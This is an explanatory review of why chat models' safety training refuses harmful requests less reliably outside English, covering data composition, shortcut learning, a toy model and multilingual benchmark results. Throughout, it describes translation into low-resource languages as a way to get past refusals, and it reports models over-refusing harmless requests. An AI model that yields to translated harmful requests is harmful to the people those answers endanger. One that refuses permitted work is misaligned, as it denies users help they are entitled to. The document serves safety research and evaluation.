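# When safety training overfits to the dominant language of its data

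## How chat models learn to refuse, and in which languages

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that generate text, which developers have trained further to answer users' questions. This further training includes safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. As far as outsiders can tell, developers do most safety training with English examples. Many models refuse harmful requests reliably in English but less reliably in other languages, and researchers disagree about how much of this difference is due to the English examples.

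Suppose a user asks a model, in English, how to make an illegal drug at home, and the model declines. The user puts the same sentence through a translation program, pastes in the Zulu version and gets the instructions. The request is exactly as harmful as before. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the pattern at scale: Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave no harmful answers to 200 English requests but gave them to 13.7% of the translated versions. (Not every model behaves this way. In the same tests Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did worst in English.)

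The model may have learned to refuse from English examples in a way that depends on English wording, or it may handle Zulu badly in general and miss what is wrong with the request. Developers should write refusals in more languages if the first explanation is right, but they mostly need more Zulu text of every kind if the second is.

Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training. English is the extreme case of a high-resource language. Studies draw the line between the two groups in different places. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early comparison of chat models across languages, counts Japanese and Arabic among the lowest-resource languages in the pretraining data, although a lot of text exists in both.

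### From raw text to refusals

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion such pieces and released with its data and intermediate versions. After pretraining, a model can continue a text plausibly, but it has no particular habit of refusing anything.

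In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to requests. Training makes each piece of an example answer more probable, given the request and the pieces before it. In their own safety training, Neuwinger and colleagues scored the model only on its predictions of the answer and used the request only as context.

After that comes preference tuning, which uses comparisons between answers. For GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), human trainers ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of answers, so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the rejected one. Write x for the request,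 y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of a frozen copy from before the stage began. DPO then pushes up the quantity

log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)],

which grows when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The frozen copy serves as a baseline and discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

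A safety training pair might contain the request "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?", the preferred answer "I can't help with entering someone's home without permission", and a rejected answer that starts explaining which windows to try. Supervised fine-tuning would use only the request and the preferred answer, while DPO would also use the rejected one. Developers also need helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar, such as "How do I get into my own flat if I've lost the key?" Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions getting into a flat. OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that stayed as close as possible to the originals, then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

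This example is entirely in English, including the words that make the request suspicious and the words that open the refusal. A developer could write the same pair in Zulu, or in forty languages. A training set's language mix is the set of languages it contains and the share of each. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Some transfer does happen. OpenAI noted in 2023 that there was some evidence that safety measures carry over to other languages, but said nobody had tested this robustly. The dispute is about how much carries over, to which languages, and why the rest does not.

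The "pieces" of text mentioned above are tokens, which several kinds of experiment count. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a single character from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. Apertus 1.0, an open Swiss model, had a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, according to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on its successor. Common English words usually have their own token. Words in scripts that are rare in the training data often break into many fragments, a problem that *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) connects with less reliable refusals. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and on everything written so far. "I can't help" might take four tokens in English and a dozen in Amharic. A measurement on the first five tokens of an answer would then cover the whole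 opening of the English refusal but perhaps only one word of the Amharic one.

### Three rates, and who does the labelling

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. The harmful-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get an answer with harmful content. The two rates are often nearly the same for English, but they can differ because an answer that is not a refusal can still be harmless. The grading rubric that OpenAI describes for GPT-4 has a separate category for such answers.

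In an invented example, one model receives the same 100 harmful requests in two languages. Requests translated to match across languages are called parallel prompts.

| | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 9 | 25 |
| Neither (garbled, off topic, too vague to use) | 1 | 15 |
| Compliance rate | 10% | 40% |
| Harmful-answer rate | 9% | 25% |

The gap between the languages is 30 percentage points by the first rate and 16 by the second. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the row of answers that are neither refusals nor harmful, and a model that writes poor Zulu will produce plenty of those. Counting only refusals can therefore make a low-resource language look more dangerous than it is, while counting only harmful answers can hide cases where the model failed to refuse but wrote too poorly to help.

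The first two rates are hard to interpret without the third, over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything in Zulu would score a perfect 0% on both. To measure over-refusal fairly, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the phrase that made each request harmful with an innocent one, which gave them harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same words. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed samples and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of what the test counts as over-refusal is arguably sensible caution.

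Labelling thousands of answers in dozens of languages is expensive, so researchers mostly use a language model as a judge to sort answers into refusals, harmful answers and harmless ones. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies, of which 23 used language models as judges and only four relied on people alone. A judge that reads Zulu poorly will mislabel Zulu answers, and its mistakes may not cancel out, so part of any measured gap between languages may come from the judge. The same review cites findings that automatic tools give significantly different toxicity scores depending on the language.

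### How English the safety data is

The usual evidence that safety data is mostly in English comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024). They started with a public list of 44 open datasets, then used other researchers' suggestions and followed up references to reach 144, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, ten were only in Chinese, and five were each in one other language. The remaining 16 combined English with at least one other language.

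The 78.5% figure is widely cited. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), for example, repeats it and blames the poor state of multilingual safety largely on English-centric datasets. But the figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it mostly describes the language in which researchers test models. Röttger and colleagues found that 112 of the 144 datasets were made for testing, and only six consisted of good example conversations made specifically for training. They also defined safety broadly, so the count includes tests for gender bias and surveys of moral opinion. Training data is likely to be English-heavy too, since the same people and habits produce both, but the figure doesn't measure it.

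Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", from the main family of computational linguistics conferences and their workshops. They discarded 28% as irrelevant and recorded by hand which languages each of the others studied. English-only papers rose from six in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that included or focused on another language rose from one to 35. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, so readers could assume that the results hold for every language. Yong and colleagues chose these conferences because they expected them to cover more languages than the big machine-learning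 conferences, so the imbalance elsewhere may well be worse.

Two systematic reviews from 2026 summarize the non-English work. Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed the full text of 68 candidate papers, kept 43 published between June 2021 and June 2025, and report that models are typically safer in English than in other languages. They also sorted languages into six classes by their digital resources and found that about 90% of the datasets included a language from the richest class, while under 8% included one from the poorest. Lemofouet and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard protocol for such reviews, and narrowed roughly 1,500 records to 50 studies, using a language model for part of the screening. They too conclude that the safety gap persists.

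Neither review can establish why. Of the studies in Krasnodębska and colleagues' collection, 86% only benchmarked finished models, without changing their training. Only 11 of the 43 papers proposed any remedy. A benchmark can show that a model refuses less in Zulu, but it can't show whether the cause is the pretraining text, the safety data or something else the developers chose, because the score reflects all of these together.

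### What developers disclose

Outsiders mostly don't know what is in the safety data of the models people use. Xu and colleagues note that the data behind this stage of training is undisclosed for most released models. Yong and colleagues went through the technical reports of 24 models near the top of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. Of these, 20 described broad multilingual support, and five mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Meta's account of its Llama 3 models is one of the fuller ones. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

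The most explicit disclosure is a 2023 footnote in which OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's pretraining data and alignment data (the examples used to shape its behaviour) were in English. OpenAI also said it had designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English and from an American point of view. This describes only one model, which is now several generations old. For current commercial models, outsiders usually have to infer the English share of the safety data from statements like this one and from surveys of public datasets. For fully open models, anyone can download the safety data and count the examples in each language.

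### Two kinds of English dominance

OpenAI's footnote combines two facts that the literature often conflates. English dominates the text from which models learn language and facts, and it also dominates the examples from which they learn to refuse. Either could produce a model that refuses in English and complies in Zulu. *All Languages Matter* offered both explanations in 2023, noting that models were generally least safe in the languages with the least pretraining text and that ChatGPT's developers had focused most of their safety work on English. Three years later, Lemofouet and colleagues still give both. When discussing transfer between languages, they report that most studies attribute the problem to uneven pretraining, and in their general discussion they stress that safety training methods rely mostly on English data.

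Poor understanding of a language and a lack of safety data in it are hard to tell apart as causes, because the same languages tend to be scarce in both general training data and safety data. Some cases do suggest one cause more than the other. Lemofouet and colleagues cite examples of a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. This looks like a lack of knowledge about the products, and if so, the model would keep recommending them however many Hausa refusals its developers added. Large models read and write French well, so if one refuses less in French than in English, the safety data is a more likely cause than poor understanding.

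Open models allow a rough comparison because their developers document the pretraining text. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's web text for English, while Xu and colleagues report that about 40% of Apertus 1.0's pretraining data was in other languages. Yet the Apertus 1.0 chat models also gave harmful answers more often after translation, in nearly every language that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. Broad pretraining was evidently not enough to close the gap, but this is only weak evidence against the pretraining explanation. Apertus's non-English text covered more than a thousand languages, many of which must have had very little.

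## Why English-heavy safety data could produce English-specific refusals

A model could learn to refuse a request such as "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without getting caught?" based on at least two cues, its meaning and its wording. "Kill" and "getting caught" appear far more often in harmful English requests than in harmless ones. In safety data written only in English, harmful meaning and such words nearly always occur together, so a model that refuses based on meaning and a model that refuses based on words would behave almost identically on the training examples. They would differ only in unusual cases, such as a harmless question like "How do I kill a frozen program?" or a translation of the original request.

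The cue for refusal is the particular English wording found in refused requests, not English itself, since the harmless training examples are in English too. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) describes this problem for verbs such as "kill", "destroy" and "attack", which mostly occur in requests that the training data pairs with refusals. The model therefore links these verbs directly to refusing, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

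### Shortcuts and mismatched generalization

Machine-learning researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because cows in its training photographs usually stood on grass. In a small demonstration, they also trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. It had learned to use position instead of shape, which was possible because either one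 was enough to label every training picture correctly.

Words are probably also easier to learn from than meaning, since spotting "kill" is simpler than working out what the user wants. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common training objective for classifiers encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to safety training by dividing a reinforcement learning run into phases. For the first 40 steps, refusals depended heavily on formatting, meaning the markers that wrap every user message. From step 40 to about step 100, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept climbing, which the paper attributes to sensitive words. After that, rewards were close to their maximum, so the model had little error left from which to learn about intent. This is an interpretation of a few training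 curves, and others are possible. But the distinction matters here because a word shortcut should create a language gap, whereas a formatting shortcut shouldn't, since the same markers surround a Zulu message.

Refusals might not carry over to other languages because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore ends up with abilities that its safety training never covered, and it may use them without refusing. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) coined the term mismatched generalization for this problem in *Jailbroken*. They listed translation as one example, though their main evidence came from text in a computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read such text. GPT-4 could, and it refused harmful requests in that form less reliably than in plain English. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem and might make it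 worse. Applied to languages, this suggests that a model is most dangerous when it reads a language well enough to give useful answers but its refusals have not yet carried over.

Mismatched generalization describes where a model's refusals fail, but it doesn't explain what the model learned instead of the intended rule. One possibility is that the model learned to refuse requests containing particular words.

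### A toy model

The following model has only two features. It is purely an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let h stand for the harmful meaning that a model detects in a request, from 0 to 1. Let w be 1 if the request contains English trigger wording, the kind that usually accompanies harmful requests, and 0 otherwise. Then

P(refuse) = sigmoid(a·h + b·w − t),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any score into a probability. The weights a and b set how much meaning and wording count, and t is a threshold. When a·h + b·w exactly equals t, the model refuses half the time.

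English-only safety data contains two kinds of example, written here as (h, w). Harmful requests in the usual words, (1, 1), come with refusals, and harmless requests in ordinary words, (0, 0), come with answers. The harmful requests score a + b − t, and the harmless ones score −t. Since a and b affect these scores only through their sum, a = 6, b = 0 fits the data exactly as well as a = 0, b = 6.

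Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Here it always moves a and b by the same amount, so if they start equal they stay equal. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on models of this type slowly approaches the max-margin solution, which separates the two groups as widely as possible for a given size of the weights. For these two examples, that solution has a = b = t, so very long training also leads to equal a and b.

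The table below sets all three to 3. Its last column shows a model that has learned to use meaning alone (a = 6, b = 0, t = 3).

| Request | h | w | Refused, equal weights | Refused, meaning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual English wording | 1 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful, no English wording, fully understood | 1 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| Harmful, no English wording, partly understood | 0.6 | 0 | 23% | 65% |
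| Harmless, English trigger wording | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Harmless, ordinary wording | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

With equal weights, a single fit produces both the language gap and over-refusal. More training on the same data doesn't fix either problem. If further training doubles all three numbers to 6, the model refuses nearly 100% of harmful English requests, but the two rows at 50% don't change, and the refusal rate for partly understood requests drops from 23% to 8%.

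*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers another explanation for why the two faults occur together. When a model is trained to refuse one request, the effect on any other request depends on how similarly the model processes the two. In the toy model, leaving the threshold aside, this similarity is h·h′ + w·w′, where h and w belong to the training request and h′ and w′ to the other one. A harmful English request has a similarity of 2 to another harmful English request, but only 1 to its own perfect translation and 1 to the question about the frozen program. Training the model to refuse the harmful request therefore affects this harmless lookalike as strongly as it affects the translation.

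### Which examples would break the tie

Developers can add harmful requests without the trigger wording, (1, 0), to the safety data and pair them with refusals. These could be Zulu translations, or English requests that put a harmful aim in bland words. Training on them closes the gap in refusals between harmful English requests and translations that the model fully understands. Training on harmless requests that contain the trigger wording, (0, 1), paired with normal answers, removes the over-refusal.

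Either addition alone leaves a bad rule available. If developers add only the (1, 0) refusals, the model could refuse whenever it finds harmful meaning or trigger wording (a = b = 6, t = 3), and it would still refuse the question about the frozen program. If they add only the (0, 1) answers, the model could require both before it refuses (a = b = 6, t = 9), and it would then answer 95% of translated harmful requests, up from 50%. That should worry developers who treat over-refusal only in English, because the fix could widen the language gap. (With unlimited training, the toy model would settle on meaning alone after either addition, since that is the max-margin solution in both cases. Real training runs stop much sooner.)

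Some evidence supports the remedy against over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and used what was left to make 248 harmless examples. These reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 general-purpose requests did, though the models also refused slightly fewer harmful requests. The general-purpose requests may have helped less because, in terms of the toy model, they are mostly more (0, 0) examples, which do nothing to separate a from b.

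Real safety data is often English-heavy rather than English-only, so it may already include a few non-English refusals, but a few may not be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on a misleading feature even when the true one predicts the answer perfectly. One cause is repetition. If the misleading feature points to the right answer in a share p of the examples, the first training steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero when p is 0.5 and 0.9 when p is 0.95. Later steps can undo this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink, so the correction is extremely slow. To test the idea, they took a balanced set of images and duplicated those where the misleading feature matched the answer until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks then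 relied more on the misleading feature, even though the duplication had added no new images.

They also found a cause in training's preference for small weights. Fitting every example by the true feature alone takes larger weights than using the shortcut for most examples and the true feature for the few exceptions. If chat models behave like these much simpler classifiers, adding a few Zulu refusals might change little, and each language's share of the data would matter as well as the number of languages.

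### Where the toy model is too simple

Unlike the toy model, real chat models don't start safety training from zero. Pretraining has already given them some representation of meaning, partly shared between languages. Gradient descent on English-only data moves the meaning weight a and the word weight b equally, so a would keep any head start it had. With a = 4, b = 2 and t = 3, the model still refuses 95% of harmful English requests, but it now refuses 73% of fully understood translations and only 27% of harmless lookalikes. A large enough head start would nearly eliminate the word shortcut, even with no non-English refusals in the training data.

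Setting w to 0 outside English is also too strict. A German request that contains "Bombe" probably triggers part of the model's response to "bomb", so the shortcut should transfer better to languages that share vocabulary with English.

At least b does not seem to be zero in practice. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) raised refusal rates by up to 49 percentage points by adding a single harm word unrelated to the request.

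A more serious problem is that the shortcut account seems to predict the wrong result. Translation removes the trigger wording from harmless requests too, so models should over-refuse less outside English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on over-refusal tests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, using a judge model to choose the better answer. In most comparisons, the judge preferred the model without safety training more often outside English than in English. A substantial portion of the non-English cases also gained less protection from the training. English trigger words alone can't produce that combination, but it could arise if a model has trouble telling harmful from harmless requests in the other language.

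### Four explanations and what each predicts

English trigger words are only one possible reason why a model refuses less in Zulu. If refusal depends on those words, a translated request loses b·w no matter how well the model understands it.

Alternatively, the model may not understand Zulu well enough to work out what the user wants. Harmful requests would then have a lower h, and confusion might give harmless ones a higher h. If h is 0.6 for harmful Zulu requests and 0.4 for harmless ones, the toy model with equal weights refuses 23% of the harmful requests and 14% of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold would mostly raise or lower both figures together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) lean toward this explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, because they found that models often separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

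The model may recognise the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the toy model, harmful Zulu requests would again be at 0.6, but harmless ones would stay at 0. The model would then have enough information to tell them apart, but the harmful requests would fall below a threshold that suits English. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) defend this view for many of the failures they studied in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They point out that refusal rates alone can't distinguish it from poor understanding. Some internal measurements are ambiguous too. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of harm, a correlation that fits either explanation.

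The remaining explanation concerns the answer, which the toy model leaves out. The refusals that models learn to reproduce are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the training answers of one widely used safety dataset were distinct, compared with 10.3% and 15.2% in two others and 20.5% in general instruction data. Much of English safety training may therefore consist of making "I'm sorry, but" a likely opening. But a Zulu request normally calls for an answer in Zulu, and making the English phrase more likely doesn't necessarily make a Zulu opening such as "Ngiyaxolisa" more likely. If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer, which researchers call shallow alignment, a model that gets past the opening without refusing will probably comply.

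This last explanation can't be the whole story for some released models, which have evidently learned more than an English phrase. Wang and colleagues identified refusal openings separately for each of their 14 languages, using the tokens that models actually produced at the start of their answers to harmful prompts. The openings in other languages could still be weaker than the English ones.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
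|---|---|
| Refusal depends on English words | Harmful English requests in bland wording also get through. The gap appears even in languages the model reads very well. |
| The model understands the language poorly | It also makes mistakes on harmless tasks in that language. Its internal activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap. More ordinary text in the language narrows the gap. |
| The model recognises harm too weakly | Its activations still separate harmful from harmless requests, but at a lower level. Boosting that signal restores refusals without teaching the model more of the language. |
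| The model learned an English refusal opening | The language of the answer matters more than that of the request. A Zulu request for an English answer meets a refusal, and an English request for a Zulu answer gets through. |

All four explanations can be true of the same model, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap is due to English wording. In the toy model with equal weights, a partly understood Zulu request loses both the wording and 0.4 of the meaning, and refusal falls from 95% to 23%. If the wording is removed first, refusal drops to 50%, so wording accounts for 45 points and poor understanding for the other 27. If the understanding is reduced first, refusal drops only to 86%, so poor understanding accounts for 9 points and wording for 63. Neither order is more correct. The English trigger words also hide weak understanding, which shows only when the request is translated.

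Fixing the gap doesn't establish its cause either. Suppose wording plays no part (b = 0) and the model detects harmful Zulu requests at a level of only 0.6. Training on Zulu refusals could raise a to 10 while t stays at 3, and the model would then refuse 95% of those requests. An experimenter might conclude that the English-heavy data had caused the gap, when the training had only compensated for the model's poor understanding of Zulu. To tell the difference, the experimenter would need to measure how well the model understands Zulu and test for over-refusal on harmless Zulu requests.

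All four explanations assume that models are safer in English, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and some other models are exceptions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models and found that 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. Many configurations were the same model at different randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, so they provide less independent evidence than 22 separate models would.

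### Is "overfitting" the right word?

Several papers call the problem overfitting, but not all mean the same thing by it. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) suggests that safety training is often overfitted to English lexical patterns, citing the success of translated harmful prompts. *PASTABench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, uses "lexical overfitting" for high safety scores that depend on trigger words such as "explode", and doesn't compare languages. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute "structural overfitting" to training data in which the requests vary widely but the refusals hardly do.

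By the textbook definition, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning, in which the model also does well on new examples of the same kind and fails only when the conditions change. A chat model that refuses 95% of English requests it has never seen, but answers their Zulu translations, has not overfitted by the textbook definition. If the trigger-word account is correct, it has learned a shortcut. The textbook definition may fit the memorised refusal phrases better.

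Calling the problem overfitting affects how a developer would try to fix it. Overfitting is usually treated with more data of the same kind, but more English refusals in the usual wording would not close the toy model's language gap. An ordinary English test set would also miss the gap, because the shortcut works in English. The evidence may not support overfitting as the cause, either. Translated prompts get past refusals under all four explanations, so their success alone doesn't show that a model has overfitted to English words.

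## Refusal rates by language in released models

Most of the evidence for a language gap comes from sending a released model the same harmful prompts in several languages and comparing how often it refuses in each. Any difference should then come from the language rather than the request.

Judge models tend to work best in English, so many researchers translate the answers back into English before labelling them. A Yoruba test of this kind uses machine translation twice, once for the request and once for the answer, and translation is often poor in the same languages where the gap in refusal rates looks largest.

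### Small open models

Wang and colleagues ran this test on three open models, with 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. They translated the requests with Google Translate, translated the answers back, and used WildGuard, a safety classifier, to label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The table gives the compliance rates as percentages.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
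|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
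| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Llama's results in English and Spanish differed by only three requests out of 572. In Korean it complied with about 167 requests, compared with 11 in English. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole reason, because Llama did nearly as well in Russian as in German. Compliance also varied considerably between models, with Gemma complying less often in Korean than Qwen did in English.

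*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers more low-resource languages. The researchers translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and sorted these and English into four tiers by how much training text exists for each. In the top tier (English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French), Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests on average. In the bottom tier the average was close to 80%, with 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 75% of requests in Yoruba, almost exactly the rate Wang and colleagues had found.

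Swahili doesn't fit the tiers. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of Swahili requests, far more than in Yoruba, although Swahili is in the higher tier. Aya-Expanse-8B, which Cohere built specifically for many languages, failed to refuse 95% of Swahili requests. This is roughly what mismatched generalization predicts if the models understand Swahili better than Yoruba. But that explanation assumes that the Swahili answers made sense, and these rates don't measure that.

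The two studies are also not fully independent, because both took requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful English instructions that has been public since 2023. If developers have trained their models on these requests or close copies, the models will refuse them in English more often than they would refuse new requests, and the gap between English and other languages will be overstated.

### What the models write instead of refusing

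Both studies measured compliance, which includes irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones. Ifebi and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it passed a coherence check and WildGuard didn't label it a refusal. Wang and colleagues also sorted answers into only two groups.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests in English and on Somali translations that Dahir, a native speaker, verified. Each model received each request once, after an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled most of the answers. A third label, "unclear", covered answers that were empty, off topic, gibberish or in an unrelated language. Dahir later added 50 harmless Somali requests and labelled those answers by hand. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

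| Model | Harmful, English: refused | Harmful, Somali: refused | Harmful, Somali: answered | Harmful, Somali: unclear | Harmless, Somali: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% (96–100) | 60% (50–70) | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% (92–99) | 25% (17–34) | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (96–100) | 7% (3–12) | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% (75–90) | 5% (1–10) | 4% | 91% | 34% |

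With three labels, Llama answered 12 requests in Somali and gave unclassifiable output for 81. With only two, all 93 would have counted as compliance, for a rate of 93%, much like its Yoruba results in the other two studies. Across all four models, refusals fell from 379 of 400 in English to 97 of 400 in Somali, while harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Aya gave more harmful answers in English (17) than in Somali (4).

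Dahir reread the 30 Somali answers and found only nine coherent passages, all by Gemma. The rest were short assertions, broken or repetitive Somali, or technical text full of code, some of which might still be useful. Gemma understood Somali best of the four models, judging by its answers to harmless requests. It refused harmful requests most reliably but also wrote nearly all the fluent harmful answers.

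These results cast doubt on Ifebi and colleagues' conclusion that the differences between languages were genuine safety failures. They reached it after nearly all answers passed a filter for incoherent text, but the filter only checked that the text was in the target language or English, had valid characters and was at least 20 characters long. On Dahir's harmless requests, Llama wrote mainly in Somali 90% of the time but stayed on topic only 6% of the time. For Qwen the figures were 88% and zero. Text like that could pass a check on language and length. So the rates near 100% probably show that refusal has collapsed, but they overstate how much harmful help a user would get.

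*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test by government AI institutes in which native speakers read the models' answers. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili), models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. Gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Models mixed languages in their answers in every language tested except English and French. When asked in Telugu whether a named man was somebody's father, one model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and explained where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

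Replies in the wrong language are hard to score because an English answer is useless to a Somali speaker who knows no English, but readable to someone who pasted in a machine translation. Models also answer harmless requests in the wrong language. *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary medical questions, found wrong or mixed languages in 17% of answers to Swahili questions and 31% of answers to Zulu questions, across ten models.

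### Refusals of harmless requests

Aya refused 34% of Dahir's harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The comparison is rough, because Dahir labelled the harmless set while the judge labelled most of the harmful set, and the 34% represents only 17 of 50 answers. Still, it seems very unlikely that harmful content triggers Aya's Somali refusals. Gemma is the only one of the four models whose Somali refusals clearly depend on what the user asked.

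Commercial models now seem to rarely refuse harmless questions in any language. *HealMed* asked each model 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages and counted outright refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. Its successor, GPT-5.4, refused none in these three languages, and the same was true of OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Ordinary medical questions are an easy test, though, because few of them look harmful.

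*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 8,400 harmless requests that look suspicious, with 100 for each of 12 topics in seven high-resource languages. A language model wrote the requests separately in each language, and Pan and colleagues kept those that looked most likely to provoke a refusal, which makes the test demanding. The German requests are not translations of the Japanese ones, so a difference between the two refusal rates could come from the requests themselves.

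### Commercial models

The first widely cited results were about commercial models. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's refusals. Deng and colleagues found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago.

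In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their 61 configurations of commercial models on MultiJail, the second study's set of 315 requests in ten languages. They collected ten answers to each request and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge them. Across the ten languages, harmful-answer rates were about 3% for DeepSeek, 2.3–4.4% for Claude, 4.2–6.6% for GPT, 3.5–11.8% for Gemini and 5.3–28.1% for Grok. GPT and Claude models generally did somewhat worse outside English, and GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok did worse in English, with a rate of 22.0% compared with 12.3% in Bengali. For all the models combined, English was the least safe language.

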